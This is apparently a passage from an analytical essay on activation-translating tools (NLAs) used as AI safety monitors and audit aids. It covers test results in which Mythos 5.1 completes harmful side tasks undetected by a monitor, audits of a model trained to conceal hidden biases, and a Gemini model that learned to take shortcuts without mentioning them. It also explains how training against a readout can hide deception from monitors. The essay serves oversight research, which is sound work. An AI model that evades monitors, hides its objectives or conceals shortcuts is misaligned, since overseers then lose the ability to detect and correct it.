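In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. The incidents that prompted this change involved behaviour that people could observe.

Lindsey also reports that tools for translating activations are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Another monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the text that Anthropic's internal agents produce. In one set of tests, Mythos 5.1 had to complete a harmful side task without that monitor detecting it. With the instructions that made it stealthiest, it succeeded in 16 to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning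 and in about 25% when the monitor could not. It wrote very little reasoning even at its highest effort setting. A monitor that reads activations could help in such cases if it makes different mistakes from the text monitor.

Translations are also only a small part of the written case for releasing a model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think that its models have no severe, widespread misalignment that the company has missed. Three concern earlier models and how training works. The fourth is the alignment assessment, and readings of activations are one part of such an assessment. For example, the check for whether Mythos 5.1 was deliberately underperforming on dangerous tasks used a grader model to review 800 transcripts and didn't use activation readings.

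The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If it is, the behavioural tests that make up much of the assessment are weaker evidence. Translated activations are one of the few ways to check how common it is, so an error in the translator could affect how much Anthropic trusts those tests.

There is less evidence of comparable use at other laboratories. OpenAI has measured evaluation awareness mainly through what models do and write. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, it mentioned activation monitoring only as a candidate. Google also discusses monitoring written reasoning in its published account of Gemini 4 Argon.

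### An audit with a known answer

The best evidence that NLAs help auditors comes from audits of a model that researchers had given a hidden objective. People did this kind of audit first, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, where four teams investigated such a model without knowing its objective. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), behavioural attacks and searches of the training data.

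Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models. Further training had made it act on 47 of them and hide that it did. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original study. The agent could exchange messages with the target, and in some runs it also had an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data.

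To win, the agent had to establish in its final report that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it put chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to show one of its odd habits, ran the NLA across the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

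Sparse autoencoders did not reveal the idea connecting the habits, and they did not reliably help, with or without the training data. The NLA helped find that connection but didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

When agents could search all the training data, an NLA still raised their win rate. But they did better when they could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. They often found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. With all the data available, they tended to assume the problem came from later training and search there. If incriminating documents exist and the auditor looks in the right place, an ordinary search may work better than a translator.

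The 12 to 15% may also be higher than an auditor could expect in practice, because the researchers knew from earlier work on the same model which layer to read, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know this.

The scoring also required judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric from an earlier study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought this rubric gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause. They adjusted the rubric until its grades matched their own on 22 reports, then froze it. This procedure is reasonable, but the resulting win rates can't be compared directly with the earlier study's.

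### When the translator finds nothing

Even with the right layer, agents with an NLA missed the objective at least 85% of the time. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a process that finds such objectives 15% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

*(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%*.

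Ten independent audits would find the objective about 80% of the time, and if all ten found nothing, the chance that the model has the objective would fall to about 2%. But ten runs with the same NLA on the same layer aren't independent. If the NLA's output never includes the objective, all ten runs will probably miss it.

An auditor can also miss a problem by never translating the activations from the relevant text. In the Mythos 5.1 audit, the investigator saw only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the NLA could help explain bad behaviour but could not expose a model that behaved perfectly for bad reasons. The broader behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2 should reduce this problem, as long as the readouts cover the relevant tokens.

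Covering the right tokens can be expensive. Suppose a 10,000-token transcript contains five tokens at which the model's plan is readable, and the auditor picks tokens at random. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five, the auditor must read a fraction *f* of the transcript such that

*1 − (1 − f)⁵ = 0.95*,

which makes *f* about 45%. At roughly 500 generated tokens per description, that comes to more than 2 million tokens for one transcript. An investigator can do better by concentrating on suspicious passages, but that again depends on the text looking suspicious.

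### When most alarms are false

A monitor that runs on every transcript has the opposite problem, because most of its flags can be wrong when bad cases are rare. Suppose it detects 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. The NLA measure also flagged 4% of Anthropic's own Claude Code transcripts for evaluation awareness, though in a sample of only 50. If 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, then 100,000 transcripts contain 100 bad ones. The monitor flags 90 of those and 3,996 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its 4,086 flags are correct.

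In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of bad cases, the share of flags that are correct is

*d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))*.

With the same monitor, this share depends heavily on where the developer uses it:

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

The last row may be closest to ordinary use. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the completions it monitored. The first row is more like a set of transcripts that another monitor has already flagged. This is a good reason to use a compute-intensive, error-prone translator on flagged transcripts, even though it is then never run on the cases the first monitor missed.

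A second monitor can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. In the example with 1 bad transcript in 1,000, requiring two independent monitors to agree would raise the share of correct flags from about 2% to 34%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, that share would rise only to about 4%. Two translators that react to the same harmless wording could therefore leave reviewers with nearly the same share of false alarms as before.

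Lowering the false-alarm rate also helps. Anthropic reports that the NLA measure flagged less than 1% of real conversations on its chat site. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 8% of flags would be correct. To make half of them correct, the developer would need a rate below 0.1% and would have to check thousands of harmless transcripts to confirm it.

### Several opaque steps in a row

An investigator and a judge model add two more networks whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Suppose the translator mentions a state in 70% of the cases where it is present, the investigator notices 80% of those mentions, and the judge scores 80% of the investigator's reports high enough to count. Together they find 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 45% of cases. Someone who sees only that final figure can't tell which step missed the others.

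Sood's planted-word test showed that a judge can miss an obvious clue in NLA descriptions, so developers should test the whole process on planted cases, not just the translator, and publish the result. This is necessary even with human review, because reviewers may never learn of a finding that Claude leaves out of the patterns it gives them.

Using Claude models at every step could also lead to shared blind spots. Anthropic tested for one related problem by asking Mythos 5.1 to grade examples of bad behaviour. It was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that another instance of Claude had produced them. That is somewhat reassuring, but the test used ordinary transcripts, not descriptions of activations.

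Because an NLA's output is prose, a reviewer may also forget that another network composed it. A probe might have given the made-up game results a score of 0.8 for dishonesty, and a reviewer would naturally ask what the probe had learned to detect. The NLA described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which reads like a witness statement. The worry is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. Anthropic's announcement of NLAs was, however, subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", though it warned further down that the text can be wrong.

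### Training against a readout

Once a developer can measure an unwanted state, it is tempting to train the model until the measurement improves. Suppose the training reward is

*r = task score − λ·m*,

where *m* is how strongly a monitor reports the unwanted state and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The model can lower *m* by behaving better or by changing whatever the monitor reads. The formula rewards both equally, so training will tend to favour whichever is easier to learn.

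*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes an example of this in written reasoning. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what a model wrote while it reasoned. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often, which would have looked like a success to anyone counting such mentions, but it more often took them without saying so. Google cites this accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

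The same could happen with a translator. If a developer penalised a model whenever its NLA's output mentioned deception, training might remove the deception. It might also move the relevant information to a layer the NLA doesn't read, or into a form the NLA hasn't learned to describe. This could happen even if the model had no information about the translator, because training would reinforce any change that lowered the penalty.

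Activations may be harder to disguise than written reasoning, because a model needs them to do a task but can often do it without writing out its reasoning. A developer could also train a new translator after the model has changed. Neither safeguard is guaranteed to work. When Dingeto tried to train small models to match their reconstructions, the training erased information that even new probes could not recover.

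Developers can create a weaker version of this pressure by using the readout to choose which model to release, even if it isn't part of the reward. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all with a true evaluation-awareness rate of 40%, and measures each with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten results will be about 35% on average. If the developer releases that version, awareness will appear to have fallen by five points when it hasn't changed. If the versions also differ in how easy they are to read, this method will tend to select one that is harder to read.

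Anthropic considers NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, which limits how much of this can happen for now, but it is trying to make them cheaper. A developer that succeeds should keep at least one readout out of both training and the choice between versions, so that it still has an uncontaminated check.

### Outside reviews

People outside Anthropic can't easily check the company's readings. Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models, but checking a claim about Mythos 5.2 would require access to that model's activations.

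The reviewers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, didn't have this access when they examined part of the August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers who work only from the report can check whether the argument follows from the evidence, but they can't translate another token or find out how often the judge is wrong. METR's reviewers expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

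The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains more generally that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He adds that this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. His objection still matters for translated activations. Anthropic could say in advance what rate of evaluation awareness would make it discount a behavioural test or delay a release. Without such a rule, nobody knows what should follow from a reported rise from 35% to 43%.

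cheema makes a narrower criticism that would be easier to act on. Confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how common evaluation awareness was in the Mythos 5.2 audit. Anthropic could fix much of this by publishing the full distribution of scores, with separate figures for awareness that the model wrote down and awareness found only in the readouts.

### A researcher's tool and a safety control

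In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described a more ambitious goal, "activation language models" that would translate in both directions between text and activations and could become the main way interpretability researchers interact with a model's internals. A researcher might ask such a model which earlier words shaped an activation, or what replacing it would do, and get an answer without running the experiment.

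This is compatible with Lindsey's statement in December that the tools are not ready to be a primary line of defence. A translator can be good enough for suggesting experiments long before it is good enough to base a release decision on, because a researcher may lose an afternoon testing a wrong suggestion, while a developer who relies on a wrong all-clear may release a dangerous model.

The two uses could still conflict. Researchers learned which of the NLA's descriptions to trust by steering models, tracing computations and searching training data. If a future translator predicts the results of such experiments, researchers will have less reason to run them and fewer chances to discover that the translator is wrong. They would need to keep running a random sample of those experiments, including ones where the predicted result seems obvious.
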